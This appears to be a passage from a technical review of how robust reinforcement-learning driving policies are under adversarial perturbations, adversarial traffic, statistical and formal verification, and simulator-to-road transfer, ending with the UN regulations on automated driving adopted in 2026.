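The calculation is also misleading for a deliberate attack. If an attacker can change 5% of decisions, and these occur independently of one another, 87% of drives contain at least one decision the attacker can change.

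The damage depends on when the action is changed. In the running example, replacing SLOWER with IDLE for one second shortens the gap from 30 to 25 m, and the policy can still brake at its next decision. Replacing SLOWER with FASTER when the gap is 8 m leaves the cars half a metre apart and closing at 10 m/s.

### How small errors build up

A policy that outputs continuous commands has no undisturbed stretch before the first change, because almost any perturbation alters its command slightly. Let $e_t$ be the distance after $t$ steps between the disturbed car and where it would have been. If one slightly wrong command adds at most $b$, and an existing deviation grows by at most a factor $K$ per step, then after $H$ steps

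$$e_H \le b\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{H-1}) = b\,\frac{K^H - 1}{K - 1}$$

With $b$ = 5 cm and 40 steps, the car stays within half a metre of its original path if the policy corrects a tenth of any deviation at each step ($K = 0.9$). If deviations persist unchanged ($K = 1$), the limit is 2 m, and if they grow by a tenth per step ($K = 1.1$), it is 22 m. A test of single decisions measures only something like $b$. It doesn't measure how well the policy recovers from deviations, which can differ widely between two policies with equally stable decisions.

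Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, measured recovery by putting the car in the wrong place. V-Max is a framework for training and testing driving policies on short scenes from recorded traffic. The researchers added random noise to the car's path during the first second, then let the policy drive. They compared a policy trained with SAC, a rule-based planner, and a policy that had learned by imitating human drivers. A drive succeeded if the car didn't collide, leave the road or run a red light:

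| Policy | Normal start | Noisy start |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Rule-based planner | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Imitation | 84.6% | 35.2% |

The imitation policy collapsed even though the test gave it accurate observations. Its training data mostly showed cars in the middle of their lanes, so it had seen few examples of how to return there after drifting. SAC learned by trial and error, so it had presumably drifted and corrected itself during training.

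The two smaller drops are less certain. Charraut and colleagues report a sample of 294 scenes, so three percentage points is about nine drives. SAC's progress score for normal starts is also identical to its score on the full validation set, so its two success rates may come from different samples.

### A planned attack on a left turn

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* tests a driving policy against an attacker that plans several steps ahead. The task is to turn left across oncoming traffic within 30 steps in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy controls only the car's acceleration, using the car's speed and heading and readings of the six nearest vehicles.

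The attacker is a second network, trained with SAC, whose only reward comes from collisions. At each step it picks a target acceleration for the car. A gradient search then looks for a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$ that moves the policy's output towards that target. The attacker can choose a target that does no immediate harm if it makes a later collision more likely.

The researchers also trained a policy, IGCARL, to withstand this kind of attacker. One constraint in its training keeps its commands similar with and without perturbation, and another discourages risky actions on clean observations. Here are the success rates over 200 drives for IGCARL and four of the six policies they compared it with:

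| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| TD3 | 74.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

TD3 is an actor-critic method that outputs a single command instead of a probability for each possible command. In a separate test, the researchers perturbed five observations and measured how much each policy's command changed. TD3's command changed the least among the comparison policies, yet TD3 almost never completed the turn at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The researchers conclude that "local smoothness does not guarantee overall robustness".

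The conclusion is right, since small changes can add up, but TD3 is weak evidence for it. The policy already collided in 22% of drives without an attack, although the study's text reports a success rate above 90%. Five observations may also be too few to include the moments when the policy is sensitive. The smoothness test seems to have limited the ℓ2 length of a perturbation to 0.1, whereas the attack's ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on 20 or more inputs allows ℓ2 lengths above 0.2. The attack could therefore reach inputs that the smoothness test did not cover.

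The study's evidence that errors build up comes from one drive at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, in which the plotted comparison policies collided between steps 15 and 20, after several steps of attack. The study doesn't report whole drives against an attacker that only maximises the immediate change in the command, so it is unclear how much the attacker's planning contributed.

In the last two columns, DARRL and IGCARL oddly do better at 0.05 than at 0.03. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so a perfect attacker would do at least as well with the larger budget. Unless the researchers retrained the policies for each budget, the attack at 0.05 must have missed perturbations at least as damaging as those it found at 0.03, and 87.2% is too high as a worst-case figure.

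### Five steps out of thirty

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses the left turn again but lets the attacker disturb at most five of up to 30 steps. At each step, the attacker decides whether to attack and which acceleration to aim for.

Even with so few strikes, at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the success rate of an ordinary PPO policy fell from 100% to 17.8%. The study did not compare these with five strikes at random moments, but in the CARLA tests with delayed inputs, well-timed delays caused about three times as many PPO collisions as random ones. Most of a drive's risk apparently lies in a few moments, and averaging decision robustness over the whole drive would hide them.

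The study's own method, Criticality-Aware Robust RL, trains a policy against this attacker. (It shares the acronym CARRL with the certified method of Everett and colleagues but is unrelated to it.) Attacked steps are rare, so the method stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also penalises differences between the policy's responses to the clean and the disturbed observation, but only at attacked steps. The best comparison policy under attack was SAC-Lag, a version of SAC with a safety constraint:

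| ε | Criticality-Aware Robust RL | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 96.33% |
| 0.03 | 96.33% | 68.00% |
| 0.05 | 95.60% | 48.17% |
| 0.07 | 61.33% | 38.67% |

The study describes 500 drives for each of five training seeds. The last row doesn't fit this, since 61.33% of 2,500 drives is not a whole number. The figure and its reported standard deviation of 0.29 would fit three runs of 200 drives. Either way, a gap of almost 23 points is too large to be due to chance.

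The trained policy is also slower, averaging 11.0 m/s without an attack, compared with 13.0 m/s for PPO. Some of its robustness may come from this lower speed, and testing a PPO policy limited to 11 m/s would show how much.

The researchers also removed the limit of five strikes and compared the policy trained on sparse attacks with one trained under continuous attack. The sparse-attack policy had a 26.83% lower collision rate but also a 6.5% lower success rate, so many of the drives in which it avoided a collision must have ended without the car completing the turn.

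### Scores that cannot be ranked together

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* presents a defense that protects a policy without retraining it. Three filters process each disturbed observation before the policy receives it. The first adds random noise to break up the attack's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal observations. The third keeps only the main directions in which normal observations vary. The policy, a highway-env DQN, then acts on the average of the three results.

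The collision rate on the motorway rose from 3% to 50% under an FGSM attack at every step. Each filter alone reduced it to about 25%, and averaging all three reduced it to 9%. On a task with merging traffic, the attack raised the rate from 1% to 69%, and the three filters together cut it to 2%.

The attack uses the gradient of the DQN without the filters, so an attacker who knew about them could probably do better. The study also doesn't report the value of $\varepsilon$, and its rewards seem inconsistent with its collision rates. Under the highway-env defaults, a full drive without a collision earns at least 26.7. If one filter alone leaves 75% of drives free of collisions, the mean reward should be at least 20, but the study reports about 7. The drives may have been shorter or scored differently.

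It is tempting to line up the protected or best-performing policies from these four studies:

| Source | Task | Disturbance | No disturbance | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* | Left turn | Every step, ε = 0.05 | 100% success | 87.2% success |
| *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* | Left turn | Up to 5 steps, ε = 0.07 | 100% success | 61.3% success |
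| *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* | Motorway | Every step, ε not given | 97% without collision | 91% without collision |
| Charraut and colleagues | Recorded scenes | Noisy first second | 97.4% success | 94.5% success |

The 94.5% in the last row doesn't show that its policy is the most robust. A noisy start is a random disturbance that ends after a second, whereas the attackers in the other rows search for harmful perturbations. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and driving without a collision is a weaker requirement than completing a turn.

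Even the two left-turn studies are not comparable. Without any attack, SAC succeeds in 100% of drives in one and 89% in the other, and DARRL in 98.5% and 82%, so policies trained with the same method can evidently differ in how well they drive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) compared six algorithms that drove from camera images in CARLA, alone and among other learning cars. TD3 was one of two that did comparatively well in both settings, but it was the worst policy in one of the left-turn studies even before the attack. A fair ranking requires the same starting positions, budget, input scale and attacker effort for every policy.

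### Other cars as adversaries

A tester can also keep the observations accurate but make the traffic dangerous. In adversarial traffic, another vehicle drives to cause a collision. This test shows whether the policy can handle states that rarely occur in ordinary traffic, and decision robustness doesn't apply to it.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested two networks that control a car following another on a motorway, with a target gap of two seconds. One was trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. In earlier tests, each had driven for ten simulated hours without a collision, even when the car ahead made emergency manoeuvres. The imitation policy looked safer because its smallest gap was 24 m, compared with 8 m for the reinforcement learning policy.

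The researchers then trained the car in front to provoke collisions, within limits on its speed and acceleration. In 100,000 episodes of up to five minutes, split equally between the two policies, the imitation policy collided 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning policy 16 times. The imitation policy accelerated to catch up whenever it was more than two seconds behind, even if the car ahead was already braking hard.

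The adversarial tests also ran far longer than the ordinary ones, about 4,000 hours per policy instead of ten. Ten hours without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 per hour. Against the adversary, the imitation policy collided at least 2.7 times per hour, so the adversary clearly created danger that the ordinary tests lacked. The other policy collided about once in 260 hours, which is so rare that ten hours of testing would probably have missed the problem in any kind of traffic.

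In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024) applied the idea to a highway-env DQN on a two-lane road. The DQN had almost no collisions in ten runs of 2,000 drives behind a car that followed a standard traffic model. It collided in 39% of drives behind a car that picked its manoeuvres at random, and in 95% behind trained adversaries. After the researchers trained the DQN further against the most successful adversary, the DQN's collision rate in the test fell to 0%.

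That zero shows that the earlier collisions were avoidable. But Doreste and colleagues froze the adversary before retraining the DQN and used the same adversary for the final test. The DQN had learned to slow down to 20 m/s, the bottom of the speed range its reward covers, and stay behind. The adversary had learned to exploit the DQN's behavior from before the retraining. A stricter test would train a new adversary against the retrained DQN.

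The left-turn studies have a milder form of the same problem, because their best policies had trained against the kind of attacker that later tested them, while most of the comparison policies had not. Testing against one new adversary may not be enough either, because Kuutti and colleagues found that each training run of their adversary converged on a single way of causing collisions, which differed considerably between runs.

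*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests policies against adversaries they did not train with. Its method, ADV-0, keeps updating the adversary as the policy improves. For a scene $X$, the ideal adversary picks the other vehicle's path $Y$ with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y \mid X) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(Y \mid X)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where $P_{\text{traffic}}$ is how likely the path is in normal traffic and $J(Y)$ is the reward the policy would earn if it met that path. A small $\tau$ makes the adversary concentrate on the worst case, and a large one keeps it close to normal traffic.

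The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms in several kinds of traffic, based on recorded scenes, and tested them in all of them. The table gives average crash rates. CAT and SAGE are earlier methods of generating dangerous traffic, and the heuristic adversary is a simpler one:

| Training traffic | Tested on recordings | Heuristic | CAT | SAGE | ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
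| Recordings only | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Heuristic | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

Training with ADV-0 gives the lowest crash rate in every column, including against adversaries not used in training, so its benefit isn't limited to its own attacks. According to the study, policies trained against other adversaries do well mainly against their own, but these averages don't show that. For example, policies trained against the heuristic adversary crash more often against it than policies trained with CAT do. Even the best policies still crash in about one in six of the ordinary recorded scenes.

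### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes 500 drives without a collision. If its true collision rate were $p$, the chance of such a record would be $(1-p)^{500}$. This falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%$$

so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of drives. With one collision in the 500, the bound rises to about 0.95%.

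Confirming a low collision rate therefore takes a very long test. A 40-second drive at 25 m/s covers one kilometre, so a tester would need three million drives without a collision to show a rate below one per million kilometres. Comparing two policies also takes many drives: about 12,000 with each for an 80% chance of telling a collision rate of 0.4% from one of 0.2%. In the ensemble defence test, which had 100 drives per condition, the protected policy's nine collisions under attack are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 16%, so it may be no worse than the undisturbed policy, which collided three times.

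The bound is valid only if the drives are independent. Repeating 100 starting positions five times does not give 500 independent drives if the simulator replays the same traffic each time. The bound also applies only to the trained policy that was tested, not to the training method in general. It is too optimistic if the tester picked that policy because it did best on the same drives.

Above all, it covers only the mix of situations in the test. If the policy always crashes in a situation that arises in one drive in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that 500 drives will not include it. If the simulator never produces the situation, no number of drives will reveal it. Doreste and colleagues' DQN had a nearly clean record over 20,000 drives behind a well-behaved car, but that record did not show how it would perform behind an aggressive one. Charraut and colleagues point out that benchmarks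 usually average over all scenes, although most scenes are easy and a few contain most of the difficulty.

### Model checking

Statistical model checking makes this kind of sampling more formal. The tester writes down a precise property, such as "no collision within 40 seconds", simulates many drives, checks the property on each, and chooses the number of drives to reach a stated accuracy. In *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping a policy safe while it learns, the number of simulated paths for an error of at most $\epsilon/2$ with confidence $1-\delta$ is

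$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Estimating the collision rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 18,445 paths, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point requires 1.8 million. The formula works for any collision rate, so it requires more paths than necessary when the rate is near zero. For example, 3,000 drives without a collision are enough to bound the rate at 0.1%. *RECREG* samples its paths from a learned model of the environment, so its final error also has to allow for mistakes in that model.

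Exact model checking calculates the probability over every possible path instead of sampling. It needs a model with a finite number of states, and dividing each of the 25 inputs of a highway-env table into only ten values would give $10^{25}$ states, so it suits smaller problems better. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates an upper bound on the probability that a network for aircraft collision avoidance allows a near miss. The bound is slightly higher than the rate in random simulations, but unlike that rate, it is guaranteed for the model of the encounter.

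This kind of guarantee can be stronger than a collision-free test record. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), model checking restricts a policy to actions that keep the probability of safety at 99.99% or more. The policy had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, which by itself would only bound the collision rate at 0.03%. The researchers acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions. If the true rate were 0.01%, a set of 10,000 simulations would still have no collisions 37% of the time.

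### Sampling rare events

When collisions are rare, a tester can make dangerous situations more common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a situation $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the test, the estimated collision rate over $N$ drives is

$$\hat p = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

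Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one in 1,000 ordinary drives, and the policy crashes in 20% of those drives and in no others. Its true collision rate is then 0.02%, so 10,000 ordinary drives would produce about two collisions. If the tester makes the car ahead do an emergency stop in half of all drives, 1,000 drives produce about 100 collisions. Each counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%, which matches the true rate. Recording 100 collisions in ordinary traffic would take about 500,000 drives.

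Counts from adversarial traffic lack this correction. The imitation policy's 11,227 collisions show that it has a flaw, but they can't be converted into a collision rate because nobody knows how often a real driver would behave like the adversary.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the policy also crashes in fog, and the test makes emergency stops more common but leaves out fog, the estimate will be too low no matter how many drives the tester adds. The estimate also depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure for emergency stops. If real drivers make them twice as often, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. Measuring how often they do requires data from real traffic.

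## What a result in a simulator says about the road

Simulator validity is how well a result in a simulator predicts the same result on the road. It can differ between kinds of results. For example, a simulator may predict braking distances well but poorly predict what a camera records in low sun.

A simulator that correctly predicts the outcome of ordinary driving can still give the wrong result in a robustness test. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s has to stop for an obstacle 75 m ahead. The simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 39 m, while the real car brakes at only 5 m/s² and needs 62.5 m. Both stop in time, so the outcomes match without a perturbation. If a perturbation delays braking by one second, each car travels another 25 m. The simulated car still stops with 11 m to spare, but the real car needs 87.5 m and hits the obstacle.

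Decision robustness measured in a simulator carries over exactly to the road for a given observation, because it depends only on the network and the observation. If a real car passes the same 25 numbers to the same network, the same perturbation changes the decision. But the simulator determines which observations arise and what happens after each action, and errors in either can make a policy look more or less robust than it is.

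### What a simulator has to get right

Sensor realism is how closely simulated readings match real ones, faults included. In the running example, a simulated radar that never loses the car ahead makes the policy look more robust than it is. Unrealistic sensors can also make a policy look less robust than it is. Rendered images can contain textures and edges that no real camera records, and a policy may fail on those images when it would handle the real scene.

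Vehicle dynamics describe how the car responds to a command. If the simulated brakes are better than the real car's, the policy can decide to brake too late for a real road and still stop in time. If the simulated steering is more sluggish than the real car's, the policy takes longer to correct each small error and looks less robust than it is.

The consequences of a wrong decision depend on how other traffic behaves. For example, if a perturbation makes the policy brake for no reason, the mistake appears harmless when the simulated driver behind always stops in time. When that driver never reacts, as in Hart and Knoll's simulations, the same mistake causes a crash that an attentive person would have avoided.

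Coverage is the range of situations that the simulator can produce. A simulator without fog or lost cargo can't reveal decisions that are fragile in those conditions. Too many dangerous scenes make the policy look more fragile than it would be on the road, unless the tester reweights them by how often they occur in real traffic.

A simulator is repeatable if running the same test again gives the same outcome. Without repeatability, a tester may mistake chance differences between runs for effects of the perturbation. But if a perfectly repeatable simulator always replays one version of the traffic, a policy may pass only because a gap happened to open at the right moment.

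### Exact states and rendered sensors

Highway-env gives the policy a table with the exact position and speed of each vehicle. In a real car, cameras, radar and tracking software would have to produce that table, so a perturbation in highway-env stands in for the errors of the whole perception system. The result shows only that this decision doesn't change if perception errors stay within 0.5 m for position and 0.2 m/s for speed. That can be useful, because someone else can check the condition by measuring the perception system's errors on real roads. But the usual perturbation budgets don't cover vehicles the system misses, vehicles it reports that aren't there, or errors that persist for several seconds.

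CARLA renders the camera image or laser scan, so the tester can disturb the raw input and let the perception software produce the errors. The test then includes more of the real car's software, but its result depends on how realistic the rendering and the disturbance are.

Test results can depend on how a disturbance such as fog is modelled. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied three fog models to the same recording from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Averaged over the fog strengths they tested, the detection software still found 95% of the objects it had detected without fog under one model, 88% under another and 77% under the third. Some of the difference may come from how each model scales fog strength. They did not compare any of the models with scans from real fog, so it isn't clear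 which figure is closest to what real fog would produce.

### The same test with different outcomes

CARLA doesn't always repeat a drive exactly, as the BranchDrive replays showed, and this is a particular problem for worst-case searches. Suppose an undisturbed policy crashes in 1% of runs of a certain scene because of chance differences. A tester tries 20 perturbations in that scene, none of which has any effect. The chance of at least one crash is still

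$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

A tester who keeps only the worst run can mistake random variation between runs for fragility in the policy. Repeating the same perturbation several times would show whether the failure recurs. The tester should also run each clean drive twice to measure how often the outcome changes without a perturbation. If two clean runs differ in outcome in 5% of scenes, and a clean and a perturbed run differ in 8%, the perturbation probably accounts for only about three of those eight percentage points.

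Results can also differ between simulators. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) tested lane keeping and adaptive cruise control under disturbed camera images, and found that whether failures occurred and how large they were changed from one simulator to another. When a system passes a test in one simulator and fails it in another, at least one of them incorrectly predicts what would happen on the road. Agreement between simulators is reassuring only if they don't share the same simplifications, such as a camera that never gets dirty. According to the study, no simulator fully reproduces the noise and wear of a particular physical sensor.

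Lambertenghi and colleagues point to research on how a simulator's realism changes the results of perturbation tests. More realistic images don't correct the braking error in the example above, and they can make the results harder to interpret. A policy trained on plain graphics may fail on photorealistic ones simply because they are new to it, and the tester could blame the perturbation. A fair comparison would therefore measure the drop in performance from clean to perturbed driving separately in each simulator, and then check which drop is closer to the one on a real road.

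### From recordings to a moving car

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared perturbation results from recorded data with those from a real Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450 m public street with curves, no lane markings and parked cars jutting into the lane. They tested two driving systems, neither of which was trained by reinforcement learning. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and was trained to imitate 150 recorded drives. The other was a conventional program that found obstacles by lidar and planned a path around them.

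The researchers collected 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations and used them in three stages. They first applied the perturbations to a recording of about two minutes and measured how much the systems' outputs changed. They then replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to see whether each perturbation ran fast enough. Finally, they disturbed the live sensor data while the car drove.

Some of the most detailed weather models were too slow for the second stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing. A new lidar scan had to be ready every 200 milliseconds, but two of the snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per scan. Five camera perturbations also exceeded their 33-millisecond limit. For rain, fog and snow, the researchers wrote simpler models that delete each lidar point with a probability that rises with distance. A road test of this kind can therefore check only the faster models, which may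 be cruder than those available in a simulator.

On the road, at least 15 of the 36 feasible camera perturbations made the drive fail at some strength. The steering error on recorded images was a poor guide to which ones:

| Camera perturbation | Mean squared steering error on recordings | Result on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| Histogram equalisation (altered contrast) | 0.65 | Completed the route at the highest strength, with very jerky steering |
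| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too sharply at strengths 3 to 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Steered too sharply at strengths 3 to 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided at strength 5, after 96% of the route |

These five were chosen to show the mismatch. Over all the camera tests, the rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so the recordings did provide some information. But none of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the road.

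That lack of overlap is less striking than it sounds. The researchers made 119 test drives, about one for each combination of perturbation and strength. With a single drive, the failure rate is either 0 or 100%, so dozens of cases probably tied for worst and the choice of five among them was arbitrary. Some failures may also have been due to chance. Several drives per case would give more reliable results.

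For the lidar system, the correlation was lower, at 0.40. Randomly dropping lidar points removed about a quarter of the detections on recorded data, but the car still completed its route at the highest strength. Impulse noise removed less than 4% of the detections, but the car failed at all three strengths. During the drives, the system briefly stopped detecting parked cars. The planner has to react to each of these gaps, but an average over the drive hides them.

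Decision robustness is also measured on single observations, so it probably has the same weakness as the tests on recordings. Failures on the road clustered in places such as the curves in the middle of the route, where errors had time to build up and the car had little room to correct them.

### Artificial rain and real rain

In the same study, Lambertenghi and colleagues also directly tested the first premise, that perturbations resemble real errors, by driving the camera system in actual bad weather, three times per condition. The system completed all three drives in ordinary conditions and one of three on a wet road. It completed none with mud on the windscreen, low sun or real raindrops.

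Artificial raindrops did not make the car fail even at the highest strength, but all three drives in real raindrops ended in a collision or a sharp turn in the wrong place. The real-weather drives covered a somewhat longer route on other days, so rain may not be the only difference. Still, a tester using only the artificial version would have thought the system safe in rain. Artificial sun glare was a better guide. It made the car fail at strengths 3 to 5, and all three drives in real sun ended in collisions.

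After the researchers retrained the network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, it completed all 15 drives, including those in mud and rain. Perturbations can evidently be useful for training even when they are too crude to predict failures. But the network trained and drove on the same street, so the result may not extend to other roads.

The study used recordings instead of a simulator, so it doesn't directly measure simulator validity. A closed-loop simulation would have let steering errors build up, as they do on the road, and might have predicted the failures better than the recordings did, though it could also have added errors of its own.

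### A proof about a racing car

*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulated model with a real car, using policies trained by reinforcement learning. The networks steered a small racing car through corridors with right-angled turns at up to 2.4 m/s, with only lidar distances as input. The aim was to prove that the car would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a strip 20 cm wide.

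This is a much stronger claim than a certificate for one decision, because the proof has to cover the car, the lidar and the network together through the whole run. The verification tool, Verisig, could handle about 40 lidar rays, while a full scan has 1,081. It could verify networks with two layers of 128 units when using 21 rays, but only a network with two layers of 64 when using 41. For the 41-ray case, the researchers split the starting strip into 100 pieces of 2 mm. Verifying each piece took more than three hours on average, and two pieces had still not finished after 24 hours. Only about a tenth of the computing time went to the network. Most of it went to the lidar model, because a ray near a corner may hit one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, and Verisig has to check every combination.

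Ivanov and colleagues then drove 12 controllers with 21 rays each, ten times per controller, in a real corridor with the modelled dimensions. Shiny surfaces there reflected some of the laser beams away, so that the lidar reported open space where there was a wall. The researchers therefore tested the car both with most of these surfaces covered and with them exposed. Adding up the runs without a crash gives:

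| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

When the surfaces were covered, about nine runs in ten were safe, so the model described the corridor fairly well. The unverified controllers did just as well as the verified ones, so the totals do not fully support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in this setting. Proofs often fail only because the tool runs out of time, so a failed proof is weak evidence of danger.

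With the surfaces exposed, the training method mattered far more than the proof. Of two verified DDPG controllers, one was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two of its ten. Their proofs were still correct for the model, but in that model every ray returns the true distance to a wall.

The tool had to split the starting strip into 2 mm pieces for the two verified DDPG controllers, compared with 5 mm for the verified TD3 controllers. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that needing smaller pieces may point to lower robustness, and in simulation a slight change in the DDPG controllers' starting position could lead to a very different path. This sensitivity was a warning about the road that the "verified" result did not give. It was a weak warning, because a controller that the tool could not verify even with 1 mm pieces was safe in eight of ten runs.

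The researchers then added the missing fault to the simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. With this fault, four controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real corridor with exposed surfaces, the same four had been safe in zero, four, nine and nine runs out of ten. The simulator now ranked them in roughly the right order, though it overestimated the safety of the worst and underestimated that of the best. But the researchers had based the fault on a scan from a real crash. They also tried and failed to train a controller that could withstand it.

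### Flaws that carry over to a real robot

Finding a flaw in simulation and confirming it on a real machine is easier than showing that a proof of safety in simulation also holds on the machine. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 780 policies for a small wheeled robot. Each policy took seven lidar distances and a target's direction and distance as input, and chose to move forward, turn left or turn right. All 780 had succeeded in at least 96% of their training attempts, so there was little reason to prefer one over another.

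The researchers used the solver Marabou to search for inputs that would make a policy drive into an obstacle when it could have turned, or turn on the spot forever. For 752 policies, it found inputs that led to a collision with an obstacle ahead or slightly to one side. Only two policies passed all six checks. Marabou found 2,126 violations of the collision properties, while gradient attacks on the same properties found 1,421, so a tester who relied on the attacks would have missed a third of the violations Marabou found.

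These policies also provide evidence that a decision can be both stable and wrong. Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if the score for moving forward beat both alternatives by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than three quarters of the leads they had recorded in ordinary runs of policies trained with the same method. In the collisions they counted, the policy therefore clearly favored driving into an obstacle. A wide lead doesn't guarantee high decision robustness, but a tester who looked for danger only among narrow leads would have missed these cases.

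Tests on the physical robot confirmed that policies flagged by the solver were flawed. Whether a counterexample transfers to the real robot depends little on the simulator, because the network will choose the same action if real obstacles produce the same seven distances. A proof of safety is harder to transfer because it has to hold for everything the robot may encounter, including sensor faults that nobody has modelled.

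The solver doesn't measure how often a flaw matters. A policy could fail one of the checks because of a rare arrangement of obstacles and still reach its target in nearly every attempt. Only two policies passed every check, so the experiment can't establish whether passing predicts better behaviour on the real robot.

### What regulators accept

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains that members voted on two identical sets of rules because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States,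 Canada and China.

UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the regulation on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety in track tests and trials on real roads as well as in simulation, and to keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley notes that under the draft technical regulation, authorities would judge whether a simulation is suitable and could demand audits or further tests.

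According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and later monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A manufacturer could therefore include robustness measurements in its safety argument, but because there is no single score to reach, it would have to justify what they show.

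Some details were still changing shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) records a suggestion from June that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, within the tool's capabilities.

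Work on the rules continues, and papers from October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs include a review of open points on credibility and testing. In another paper, Japan asks whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements, because their behaviour is hard to explain and reproduce. Separate talks about letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules have not yet settled how to grade credibility or how large the safety margins should be, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

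The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to their recitals on EUR-Lex, the rules left vehicles produced in unlimited numbers to a later stage. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on assessing the credibility of a virtual test tool. The UN rules for driver assistance, where a person remains responsible for the car, have an annex on the same subject, published on EUR-Lex.

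### Validation without field data

IRT SystemX says its patented evaluation method needs no field data. This is an advantage for finding flaws, because a team can build dangerous scenarios, search for decisions that a small error would change, and repair the policy before any car exists. The wheeled robot shows that flaws found this way can be real.

A simulator result isn't enough for approval. The UN rules require road trials in any case, and a manufacturer also has to show that its simulator is credible, which probably requires measurements from real sensors, brakes and traffic. In the racing-car experiment, for example, nothing in the original model indicated that shiny walls would matter, and the simulation came close to the real results only after the researchers had seen real faults.

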